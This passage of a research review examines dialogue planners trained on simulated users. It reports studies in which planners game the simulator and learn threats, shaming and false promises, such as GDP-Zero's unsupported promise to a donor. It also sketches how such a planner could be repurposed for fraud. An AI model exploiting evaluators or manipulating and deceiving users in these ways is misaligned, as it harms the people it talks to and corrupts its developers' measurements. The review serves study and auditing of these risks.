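Here $V(a)$ is the act's true value with a real person, $b(a)$ is the simulated user's consistent error about that act, and $\varepsilon(a)$ is random error. More simulations shrink $\varepsilon(a)$ but leave $b(a)$ unchanged, so the planner chooses badly when the simulated user overrates some acts more than others.

Suppose a logical appeal is truly worth 0.4 and shaming the user is worth 0.2, but the simulation overstates the value of shaming by 0.3, so it appears to be worth 0.5. The table shows what happens when each try has a random error of 0.2 and the planner tries both acts equally often, then picks the one with the higher average.

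| Tries per act | Chance of choosing shaming | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.27 |
| 16 | 92% | 0.22 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 0.20 |

A coin toss would average 0.30, so even the shortest search does worse than chance, and the longest does worst. The extra simulations make the planner's estimate of the simulated user's preference more certain, but that preference is wrong.

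Research on mathematical reasoning shows a milder form of this. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared search guided by a learned evaluator with repeated sampling, in which a model writes many solutions. Guided search did better at first but improved more slowly as the number of samples grew. In one comparison, repeated sampling overtook it at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. The gap was larger on harder problems.

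The result can also get worse in absolute terms. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied methods that generate several answers and favor those that an imperfect evaluator scores highest. As these methods select more strongly, the true quality of the answers first rises and then falls, and the paper shows that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of them. Lengthening a dialogue planner's search might therefore improve its results up to a point and then worsen them, but nobody appears to have measured where that point lies with real users.

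### A planner that passed its own test and failed another

*LOGIGEN* (2026) shows the same problem in conversation. It trained two versions of a customer-service agent, both language models, on requests from a simulated customer played by DeepSeek-V3.2. The customer's temperature was 0.1 for one agent, which made its replies predictable, and 1.0 for the other. Both agents were then tested with the DeepSeek-V3.2 customer and with one played by GPT-4.1.

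The agent trained with the predictable customer received higher rewards, and its scores with that customer stayed high. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, this agent's score on shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer received lower rewards, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the first agent's.

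A program checked whether each task had succeeded by comparing the final database with the correct one, so the agent could not gain by flattering an evaluator. *LOGIGEN* attributes the scores to the agent learning phrasings that drew hints or favorable replies from one particular model. The scores fit this explanation, but would also fit more ordinary overfitting, in which the agent merely got used to one style of message.

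PPDPP and DPDP were trained with simulated users at temperature 0, the setting Deng and colleagues chose, which made those users even more predictable than the one that misled the service agent.

### Measuring a planner's habits

*Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the dialogue planners GDP-Zero, DPDP, PPDPP and TRIP for this problem. The tests cover bargaining, emotional support and charity persuasion, using GPT-4.1, LLaMA-3-70B and Qwen-32B. GDP-Zero relies on search, DPDP combines search with a trained network, and PPDPP and TRIP learn by trial and error with simulated users.

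Their main measure is preference bias, $B$, which comes from Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*. It is based on the planner's disagreements with human supporters. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times the planner picks act $i$ where the human used act $j$. Each act gets a preference score $p_i$, which starts at 1 and which a program updates repeatedly:

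$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_j/(p_i+p_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(p_i+p_j)}$$

An act's score rises when the planner uses it in place of other acts, and falls when the planner uses others in its place. The program then scales the scores so that they average 1, and $B$ is their standard deviation:

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-1)^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of acts. Suppose there are only two acts, and the planner makes a suggestion 30 times where the human asked a question, but asks a question only 10 times where the human made a suggestion. The scores have a ratio of 3 to 1, so they are 1.5 and 0.5, and $B$ is 0.5. If the two mistakes were equally common, $B$ would be 0. With eight acts, as in emotional support, the highest possible value is about 2.65.

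A low $B$ therefore means only that a planner's mistakes don't favor particular acts, and the planner may still choose badly. $B$ also depends on treating the human's move as correct. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they identified the appropriate act in simulated conversations, where no human made a move.

Their second measure, Shannon entropy, needs no human reference. If the planner uses act $a$ in a share $q(a)$ of its turns, then

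$$E = -\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)$$

Entropy is 0 if the planner always uses the same act and highest if it uses all acts equally often. It doesn't measure whether the variety is appropriate, since a planner that picks acts at random also has high entropy.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether bias affects the quality of support. Annotators rated 16.7% of plain ChatGPT's replies as poor. When a small network trained on human conversations chose the acts, $B$ fell from 1.38 to 0.36 and the share of poor replies fell to 8.0%. Asking ChatGPT to revise its own reply raised $B$ to 1.60 and the share of poor replies to 21.2%.

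However, the link isn't simple. In another version, ChatGPT criticized its reply and then revised it, which raised $B$ to 1.53, yet annotators preferred the revised replies to the originals by 51% to 25%. The trained network also picked the right act more often, which may explain much of its benefit.

### How far the planners narrowed

The table averages Huang and colleagues' results over the three language models. Plain prompting and ProCoT, which adds reasoning to the prompt, are the baselines.

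| Method | $B$, bargaining | $B$, support | $B$, persuasion | $E$, bargaining | $E$, support | $E$, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 1.62 | 1.77 | 2.05 |
| ProCoT | 1.74 | 1.53 | 0.90 | 2.28 | 2.53 | 3.92 |
| PPDPP | 2.31 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 0.74 |
| TRIP | 2.07 | 1.75 | 2.22 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.91 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.36 | 1.88 |
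| DPDP | 1.84 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1.90 |

PPDPP and TRIP, the two planners without search, narrowed their choice of acts the most. The extreme case was PPDPP with GPT-4.1 in persuasion, where $B$ was 2.92 and entropy was 0.26. Entropy that low means the planner chose a single act more than 90% of the time. A human persuader who repeated one kind of appeal that often would seem odd, but the simulated donor evidently rewarded it.

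In emotional support, the planners with search had less bias than plain prompting with all three language models. In bargaining they had more, and with LLaMA, GDP-Zero's $B$ was almost twice as high as plain prompting's. A planner can also improve on one measure and get worse on the other. With GPT-4.1 in emotional support, GDP-Zero lowered $B$ from 1.38 to 1.20 but cut entropy from 1.32 to 0.61, so its mistakes favored particular acts less, even though it used a narrower range of acts overall.

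The comparison is unfair to TRIP. Its $B$ scores in the main results are identical to those from a later test with varied personas, while the other planners' scores come from simulated users without personas. Without personas, TRIP's $B$ averaged 1.63 in bargaining, 1.57 in emotional support and 1.86 in persuasion. In bargaining, TRIP showed less bias than either planner that uses search, so training doesn't always narrow a planner more than search does.

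Huang and colleagues suggest that search stays broader because it considers several acts afresh at every turn, while a trained network retains the preferences it learned. Another possibility is that GDP-Zero's search is too weak to find the simulated user's weaknesses. With ten rounds of search, it relies heavily on the language model's initial guess, whereas PPDPP can adapt to the same simulated user over 1,000 conversations. If this is right, GDP-Zero's bias should rise with the number of rounds. Huang and colleagues didn't vary that number, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

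Some narrowing may also be harmless, because a good planner will often use one act if it is best in most situations. Kang and colleagues' result makes this less likely for emotional support. Their network, trained only on human conversations, had a $B$ of 0.36, while PPDPP, trained with simulated users as well, averaged 1.45. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and tests.

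### Where does the bias come from?

To find the source, Huang and colleagues varied which language model played the system, the simulated user and the evaluator. Three models in three roles give 3³ = 27 assignments, so testing four planners on three tasks took 324 experiments.

They compared the planner's mix of acts under each pair of assignments, using a convergence score:

$$C(P,Q) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a\left(P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}\right)$$

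where $P$ and $Q$ are the two mixes and $M$ is their average. A score of 1 means that the mixes are identical, and 0 means that they have no acts in common. If one planner uses questions 95% of the time and suggestions 5% of the time, and another does the reverse, they score 0.29.

In bargaining, scores were between 0.2 and 0.4 when the model playing the seller changed, and between 0.6 and 0.8 when only the system or the evaluator changed. In emotional support, changing the simulated user gave even lower scores, between 0.1 and 0.3. A planner can therefore learn almost the opposite habits when a different company's model plays the user.

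A planner should adapt to its user, so a low score isn't a fault in itself. But the real buyers and sellers on Craigslist stay the same whichever model a developer picks. If the planner develops three very different styles for the same task, at most one can suit real people well. The score also measures how much the mix of acts changes, not the amount of bias. The experiment therefore shows that the simulated user largely determines which acts a planner favors, a slightly weaker claim than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that it is the main source of the bias.

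Their account of the evaluator contradicts itself. They report scores of about 0.4 in persuasion and 0.8 in emotional support when the evaluator changes, which would mean that the evaluator matters much more in persuasion. But they also say that evaluators agree about whether someone has donated and judge emotional progress differently, which would mean that it matters more in emotional support. If the scores are right, the evaluator matters in persuasion about as much as the simulated seller does in bargaining.

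### Do varied personas help?

Training with many kinds of simulated user seems an obvious remedy, since no single trick should work on all of them. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving the simulated users personas like those in TRIP.

Preference bias didn't fall in any of the 36 combinations of planner, model and task. It rose in all of them, by 0.28 on average. The increases ranged from 0.03, for GDP-Zero with LLaMA in persuasion, to 0.97, for GDP-Zero with GPT-4.1 in emotional support. (The text attributes this last increase to PPDPP, whose bias rose by only 0.05 in that test.)

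However, according to a note under the table, the difference between planners with and without personas was not statistically significant. An increase in all 36 comparisons would be extremely unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they share models, tasks and planners. Huang and colleagues also don't describe the test they used. The results support their claim that personas failed to reduce bias, but are weaker evidence that personas made it worse.

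Huang and colleagues suggest that personas turn simulated users into stereotypes. A user whose profile calls for logical thinking may accept a credibility appeal every time, while a real person with the same trait would do so only sometimes. The planner could then learn one tactic that reliably works on each persona. This is their interpretation, which they didn't test separately.

Personas may still improve results in other ways. Suh and colleagues compared general-purpose assistants on requests from real users, with language models as judges. An assistant trained with a plain role-playing model as the simulated user beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Adding personas and real opening messages raised this to 61%, and training with a simulator that was itself trained on human messages raised it to 68%. Using a larger role-playing model made little difference.

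### Threats, shaming and deception

A planner that uses too many logical appeals may be dull but does little harm. Huang and colleagues added harmful acts to the usual list to see whether planners would adopt them too.

| Task | Added acts |
|---|---|
| Bargaining | Threats, aggressive demands, subjective criticism |
| Emotional support | Minimizing the problem, interrupting, confronting, directing |
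| Persuasion | Excessive requests, coercion, shaming, deception |

(They mention four for bargaining but name only three.) In a preliminary check, the language models followed their instructions 81% to 86% of the time, depending on the task. Huang and colleagues then trained two planners for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, with GPT-4.1 in the simulation, and tracked how often each planner chose the added acts.

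Both planners used these acts more as training went on, and their success rates often rose at the same time. In bargaining, planners that made many threats closed more deals. In emotional support, telling the user what to do or playing down the problem led to more conversations that counted as successes. The planners learned to prefer these acts without being instructed to, because training rewarded success regardless of how they achieved it.

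For example, in one printed negotiation, the buyer offers $380 for a sofa and loveseat. The table shows what followed each of the buyer's later messages.

| Buyer's next move | Huang and colleagues' label | Seller's price |
|---|---|---|
| – | – | $550 |
| Calls the style bulky and dated | Subjective criticism | $520 |
| Warns that the seller may have to pay movers | Threat | $500 |
| Cites similar sales at around $430 | Information | $480 |
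| Offers $420 as a final price | Aggressive demand | $450 |
| Says $450 is above the limit | Counter without a price | $430 |
| Offers $420 now or no deal | Threat | $420 |

The price fell after every message, by an average of $22.50 after the four inappropriate moves and $20 after the two ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues present this as a seller giving in to psychological pressure, but the seller seems, at least in this conversation, to respond more to persistence than to threats. This fits Moore and colleagues' earlier finding that repeating a claim moved simulated users further than real arguments did.

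The labels are also broad. "Now or no deal" is common in ordinary haggling, and few sellers would call it a threat. Shaming a potential donor or playing down someone's distress is more clearly wrong, so the results for persuasion and emotional support are more worrying than those for bargaining.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers supplied the harmful acts, so it shows that planners will choose such acts when they are available, but not that planners invent them. It followed only two planners during training. GDP-Zero has no training phase, so it can't have been one of them, and the experiment doesn't show whether search alone would favor these acts. Language models also played all the partners, although Huang and colleagues introduce the experiment as a test of real-world dialogue quality.

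Threats that work on simulated users could make a planner more unpleasant and less successful with real people. Zhou and colleagues note that simulated customers keep cooperating when an agent makes mistakes and never express real frustration. Lewis and colleagues found that people often preferred no deal to giving in to a stubborn opponent.

Huang and colleagues conclude that preference bias drives planners towards unethical acts. Their experiment doesn't establish that the bias is the cause, because they didn't train planners with different amounts of bias and compare how often each chose the added acts. A simpler explanation is that both problems arise because the planner learns whatever the simulated user rewards.

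### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The most direct remedy is to make simulated users more resistant. Huang and colleagues recommend training them to counter the planner's tricks, but did not test this. Earlier planners offer indirect evidence. TRIP, introduced in *Strength Lies in Differences!* (2024), trains against varied users who resist persuasion, yet it was one of the two most biased planners in Huang and colleagues' main results. UDP, from *Simulating Before Planning*, focuses on the personas it handles worst and did well in its own simulated tests. Huang and colleagues did not include it, so its preference bias is unknown.

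Training a simulated user on resistance from real conversations looks more promising than prompting it to resist. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations and on 13 difficult habits found in such conversations, including withholding some criteria, gradually changing the requirements and not answering clarifying questions. Across eight kinds of task, agents that practiced with this user did better with nine other simulated users than agents that practiced with GPT-5.5. This is good evidence that the agents had learned less about one particular model. However, the nine test users were also simulators, and Phan and colleagues did not measure preference bias.

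*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) likewise proposes training the simulated user to behave more like real ones. The aim is to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever they are told, because an agent can learn to get the simulator to approve without completing the task. The best evidence for training simulators on human data still comes from Suh and colleagues, because their study included real people. They also found that assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse when tested with the simulator trained on human messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator did well with role-playing models it had not been trained with.

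Using several simulated users could cancel out some of their individual errors. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) found that averaging several evaluators made tree search more reliable in reasoning tasks. How much this would help a dialogue planner depends on how similar the simulated users' errors are. If $K$ simulated users each misjudge an act with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the error of their average is

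$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and four independent users, the error falls to 0.10. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.16, and adding more users cannot bring it below 0.14.

Both kinds of error seem to exist. Huang and colleagues' role experiment suggests that models from different families reward different acts, and averaging across models would reduce those differences. But *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated users revert to an assistant's polite, cooperative manner. If they all give in to persistence, averaging won't remove that error. *LOGIGEN* recommends mixing models but tested only a higher temperature, which helped and requires no extra resources.

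A second simulated user can also help developers decide when to stop training. In the *LOGIGEN* experiment, the scores with GPT-4.1 showed when further training began to do harm, while the training rewards and the scores with the familiar customer showed no problem. This check would miss any weakness that the two simulated users share.

Huang and colleagues also suggest a penalty for relying on a few acts. A common form adds the entropy to the reward:

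$$R' = R + \beta E$$

where $\beta$ sets how much variety counts. They didn't test it, and on its own it could backfire. The bonus favors using every available act, so if shaming is on the list, a planner could raise its reward by shaming some users. A penalty for departing from what skilled people do in the same situation would avoid this, but it would need good human examples.

Another option is to train the planner on recordings, so that it has no simulated user to exploit in training. Kang and colleagues trained a network this way for emotional support, and it had a low preference bias. LDPP, by He and colleagues, also learns from recordings but was tested on simulated users, so its success rate may be inflated even if it didn't learn to exploit them. A planner that learns only from recordings can also copy people's bad moves.

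The last remedy is to leave harmful acts off the list so that the planner can't choose them. This doesn't prevent narrowing, since Huang and colleagues found the strongest preference bias with the ordinary acts. It also doesn't control the wording. Kang and colleagues found that a message doesn't always match the chosen act, and even one that does can contain a lie. GDP-Zero has no act called "deception", yet it made a hesitant donor an unsupported promise about how the charity would spend their money. Its search keeps whichever wording gets the best response from the simulated user, so a false promise that works in simulation has a good chance of reaching the real user.

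## Does planned persuasion make manipulation by AI more likely?

Planning might make unsupported promises, like the one GDP-Zero made to a hesitant donor, more common, more effective, or both. The evidence that it makes them more common is indirect, and the evidence that it makes them more effective is even weaker.

### What counts as manipulation?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses "persuasion" broadly, for any attempt to change what someone believes or does. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons, so the attempt succeeds only if these survive the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate causing of a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. Coercion,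 which takes options away, and nudging, which rearranges them, are separate categories.

In the experiment reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) count persuasion as deceptive when the persuader purposely steers someone towards a wrong answer, whatever the method. They would count a persuader who did this using only true but one-sided facts as deceptive, while Akbulut and colleagues would need to look at how the persuader used the facts.

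Both definitions depend on what the persuader intends, which makes them hard to apply to a dialogue planner. If GDP-Zero sends a false promise because the promise scored well in simulation, nobody decided to deceive the donor, and the developer may never see the message. The planner's lack of intent might excuse it under a definition that requires a deliberate act, but not under one based on the message itself.

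Akbulut and colleagues measure manipulation by looking for eight tactics in the message: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making someone doubt their surroundings, making someone doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. A chatbot that shames a potential donor causes harm in the process even if the person gives nothing, because it tried to bypass their judgment. Harm in the outcome occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off.

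### Why search could make it worse

Yu and colleagues call GDP-Zero "fundamentally goal-agnostic" and name scamming as a possible abuse. Only its prompts and its list of dialogue acts are specific to charity. Someone could turn it into a planner for fraud by changing the evaluator's test question to "Would you be willing to transfer the money today?" and rewriting the other prompts and the acts to match. Wang and colleagues, who use search to train persuaders, also warn that people could misuse such systems to impersonate humans or manipulate beliefs.

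Any language model can take on a dishonest goal from its prompt, but planning also lets it rehearse. A human con artist can practice a story, but a planner can test several versions of it on a simulated copy of the victim before each reply. The victim sees only the version the planner sends and can't know about the others.

The score that decides between the versions also ignores how a message works. GDP-Zero's evaluator has no label for a user whom the message has misled. Suppose an honest message has an average value of 0.40 and a misleading one 0.45. If they carry out the same act, the planner sends the misleading one. A developer could subtract a penalty:

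$$V'(m) = V(m) - \lambda M(m)$$

Here $V(m)$ is the average value of message $m$, $M(m)$ is 1 if a detector finds a manipulative tactic in it and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty for such a tactic. With any $\lambda$ above 0.05, the honest message would score higher. But the search would then favor manipulative messages that the detector misses, because they avoid the penalty.

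Search also creates more chances for a bad message to turn up. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on public policy, a model with a hidden persuasive goal used at least one of the eight tactics in 8.8% of its replies, even though its instructions didn't ask for them and told it not to deceive. If every candidate message carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one manipulative message among ten would be

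$$1 - (1 - 0.088)^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Candidate replies for the same turn resemble each other, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, a manipulative reply would often be available, and whether it reached the real user would depend on how the simulated user reacted. That is a poor safeguard, given that planners learned to threaten and shame because simulated partners rewarded it.

### When the goal is to keep people talking

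It is harder to identify a victim when the goal is only to keep the user talking than when it is to scam them. Keeping the user talking was one of the two goals that Chen and colleagues gave SCOPE, and they rewarded the planner for the length of the user's messages. They said a company might want longer messages because these suggest a more engaged user and bring in more money for the many providers that charge by the token.

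A long conversation isn't harmful in itself, since the user may be writing more because the chatbot is helping. But the reward is the same if they write more because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them or has made them anxious. Chen and colleagues tested harmful content as a separate reward, so their results don't show whether a planner that maximizes length also makes conversations more harmful.

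The word "engagement" can also refer to persuasion. Wang and colleagues present their method as a way to increase user engagement, but in the charity task they define engagement as the simulated donation divided by $2, the largest possible amount. A user who talks at length but donates nothing therefore scores zero. Their training raised donations but left the length of conversations almost unchanged, at just under 19 turns. In emotional support, they define engagement as the user having expressed all their negative thoughts and feelings, which is closer to what the user might want.

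### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion didn't use dialogue planners, but they show which changes make a chatbot more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their view, and rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

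The table shows how many points various changes added. Most of the starting effects come from the *Science* version of Hackenburg and colleagues' study. The gain from extra computation is a projection.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to GPT-4.5 instead of reading a 200-word message from it | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Sending the best of 12 replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
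| Training with ten times as much computation | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Sending the best of 12 or 20 replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The effects partly lasted. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations with real people to predict how far a participant's view would move. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This was the closest their experiment came to search, and it resembles a search one move deep with the scoring model as the evaluator. The system didn't simulate the participant's answer or any later turn, and neither did the models in the other large experiments described below.

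Choosing among replies made the open models about a third more persuasive, but the commercial ones only about 6% more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were more alike, which left less to choose from. The researchers also assigned each conversation one persuasion strategy at random, so all the candidate replies in it followed the same strategy. They expect that choosing across strategies would work better. A dialogue planner does this when it compares a logical appeal with an emotional one, so its gain could be larger than 6%, although GDP-Zero's own trial was too small to show it.

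The result in the last row of the table weakens part of the case for concern. Rehearsing on a model of the target is most useful if different people need different messages, but telling the persuading model a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, made it hardly more persuasive.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect. In the experiment, 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents had personal data about the participant. When GPT-4 with these data and the human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64.4% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.6). Gizmodo reported that GPT-4 did no better than people without the data.

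The two results conflict less than they appear to. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without personal information, whereas the 64.4% figure comes from comparing a model that had such information with human debaters, and its interval is wide. A planner adapts mainly to what the user has just said, and neither study isolated the effect of doing so. This adaptation may account for part of the large gain from conversation over a fixed message.

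### What persuasion does to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found that facts and evidence worked better than storytelling. Telling the model to appeal to participants' moral values worked less well than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies they tried, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Rational persuasion relies on facts, but many of these claims were wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

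Selecting the most persuasive of 12 replies to send also lowered the share of accurate claims from the open models by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had asked for false claims, but the scoring model rated replies only on persuasiveness. The drop is small, but it was measured in conversations with real people, so it is better evidence than any result from planners' tests on simulated users. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and selection, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

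The falsehoods don't seem to have made the messages more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a planner that rewards persuasion could misinform people even though honest messages would have worked equally well.

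Liu and colleagues measured how far a persuader can move someone away from a correct answer. They paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some took it alone, and the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion, without knowing which. The researchers randomly chose whether the persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer to each question.

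| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether it argued for correct or wrong answers. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was significantly better than the earlier human persuaders only at promoting wrong answers.

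On the first question of the quiz, participants followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, but this lead shrank by roughly one point per question. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After participants had confidently rejected one of these answers, they followed Claude 61% of the time, down from 73%, while rejecting a human persuader's wrong answer made no significant difference. People can evidently learn to discount a model that misleads them. Someone who talks to a fundraising chatbot once has less opportunity to do so, and a planner that scores only the current conversation doesn't account for trust lost beyond it.

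### Do manipulative tactics work on people?

Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often a model manipulates and how often people change their minds. Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, while the other had no such instruction and was not allowed to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

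The researchers recorded changes of opinion and also asked participants to act on them. In the policy studies, for example, people could sign a petition or give up part of their bonus for a cause. (The organizations were invented, and participants learned this afterwards.)

In the policy conversations, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the versions with and without the instruction were about equally successful. Both changed more opinions than the cards did. With investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a belief that the participant already leaned towards, but not significantly better at reversing one or getting people to invest their bonus. Its advantage was clearer with supplements, where it reversed more people's preferences than the cards or the other version did.

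People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned other people. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

The result on guilt is the most interesting one for planners. If shaming works on simulated donors but not on real ones, practice in simulation could make a chatbot more manipulative but less persuasive. This would increase the harm from the process of persuasion but not from its outcome.

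Simulation can also overstate how often a model manipulates. Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of manipulative tactics in artificially generated conversations than in those with people, for both versions of the model. Developers who test a planner only on simulated users could therefore misjudge how often it attempts manipulation as well as how often it succeeds. Results from real people do not always generalize across countries either. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

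### How much would planning add?

Crowdworkers rated GDP-Zero less manipulative than plain ChatGPT, so planning can apparently make a persuader gentler. But GDP-Zero had a charitable goal and no openly harmful acts to choose from, so the ratings are weak evidence about a planner that could choose such acts.

A better objection is that success with simulated users may not transfer to people. If it doesn't, a planner can't talk people into harmful decisions, although it can still try. This protection depends on planners continuing to rely on role-playing models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their scoring model on real conversations, and it worked on real people. SCOPE also used real conversations to learn how dialogue develops, though for other goals. A company with millions of recorded conversations could train both the simulation and the scoring on its own users.

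Another objection is that models already persuade without search. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. If a strong model can do this without search, search may add little, and the 6% gain for commercial models is consistent with this.

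It is less clear whether models persuade better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference in persuasiveness of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. But results varied widely between studies, and several used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the average is a poor guide to current models.

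More recent evidence suggests that models are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) compared 13 computer science students with nine systems built on three language models in political debates, in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. Crowdworkers who read excerpts ranked all nine systems above every student. When a program picked the winner by formal rules of argument, the systems did much worse and the students were competitive. The gap between the two results was wider for systems in which one component proposed sentences and another chose the most persuasive ones. These systems chose sentences without lookahead, and the readers were judging other people's debates, but this is another case where choosing for persuasiveness improved the impression more than the argument.

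Search may matter more for small models than for large ones. Selection raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Someone trying to avoid a large company's safeguards could use a small model and make up for its weakness with extra computation.

Planning for engagement could also aid persuasion by keeping users in conversation longer. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people outside a paid survey would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot. A planner that kept them talking would give a persuasive model more time to influence them, even if its arguments got no better. SCOPE achieved its longer conversations only with simulated users, so it may not have the same effect on real people.

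### What a saved search tree could show

Planning could help to expose manipulation because the search produces a record of the alternatives. When a model replies directly, there may be nothing to examine except the reply. GDP-Zero normally discards its search tree, but a developer could save it, along with the messages the planner considered and their results.

Suppose the planner has decided on a credibility appeal and has three wordings for it, with these invented values:

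| Message | Average value | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| "Every cent goes to children and none to promotion." | 0.45 | Yes |
| "The charity publishes accounts that you can check." | 0.41 | No |
| "The charity has worked with children for over a century." | 0.36 | No |

An auditor could see that the planner rejected an honest alternative because the false promise scored 0.04 higher. A single value estimate is typically off by about 0.14, so the false promise may not have been the better choice even in simulation.

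Records from many conversations would allow a more general test. An auditor could compare the share of manipulative messages among those the planner sent with the share among all those it considered:

$$L = \frac{p_{\text{sent}}}{p_{\text{considered}}}$$

If 9% of the candidate messages are manipulative but 18% of the messages sent are, $L$, the ratio of the two, is 2, and the search favors manipulation. If $L$ is 1, the manipulation comes from the model that writes the messages, and removing the search wouldn't reduce it. If $L$ is below 1, the search filters out some of the manipulation, and GDP-Zero's search might do this.

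Somebody would have to label all the simulated messages, and a conversation with ten planned messages involves roughly 90 to 270 simulated exchanges at the settings Yu and colleagues used with people. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find manipulative tactics, after comparing its judgments with thousands of human annotations. They made this comparison only for public policy, so an auditor would need to repeat it for bargaining or emotional support.

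The tree shows that a message did well with the simulated user, but not why the model wrote it. In SCOPE's tree, an auditor could read only the candidate replies and their values. A model that has learned from earlier searches, like the one Wang and colleagues trained, has no tree when it talks to users. The evidence is then in the training data, where an auditor could find the preferred reply in which the persuader claims that it will donate $2.

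A scammer would presumably delete the records. Audits of this kind can only reach developers who cooperate or whom the law compels to.

### What the law and company tests cover

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some uses of AI that involve subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Under the article, a technique's effect on behavior matters as well as its objective. This is relevant to a planner because the search may find a technique that nobody intended. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only to practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

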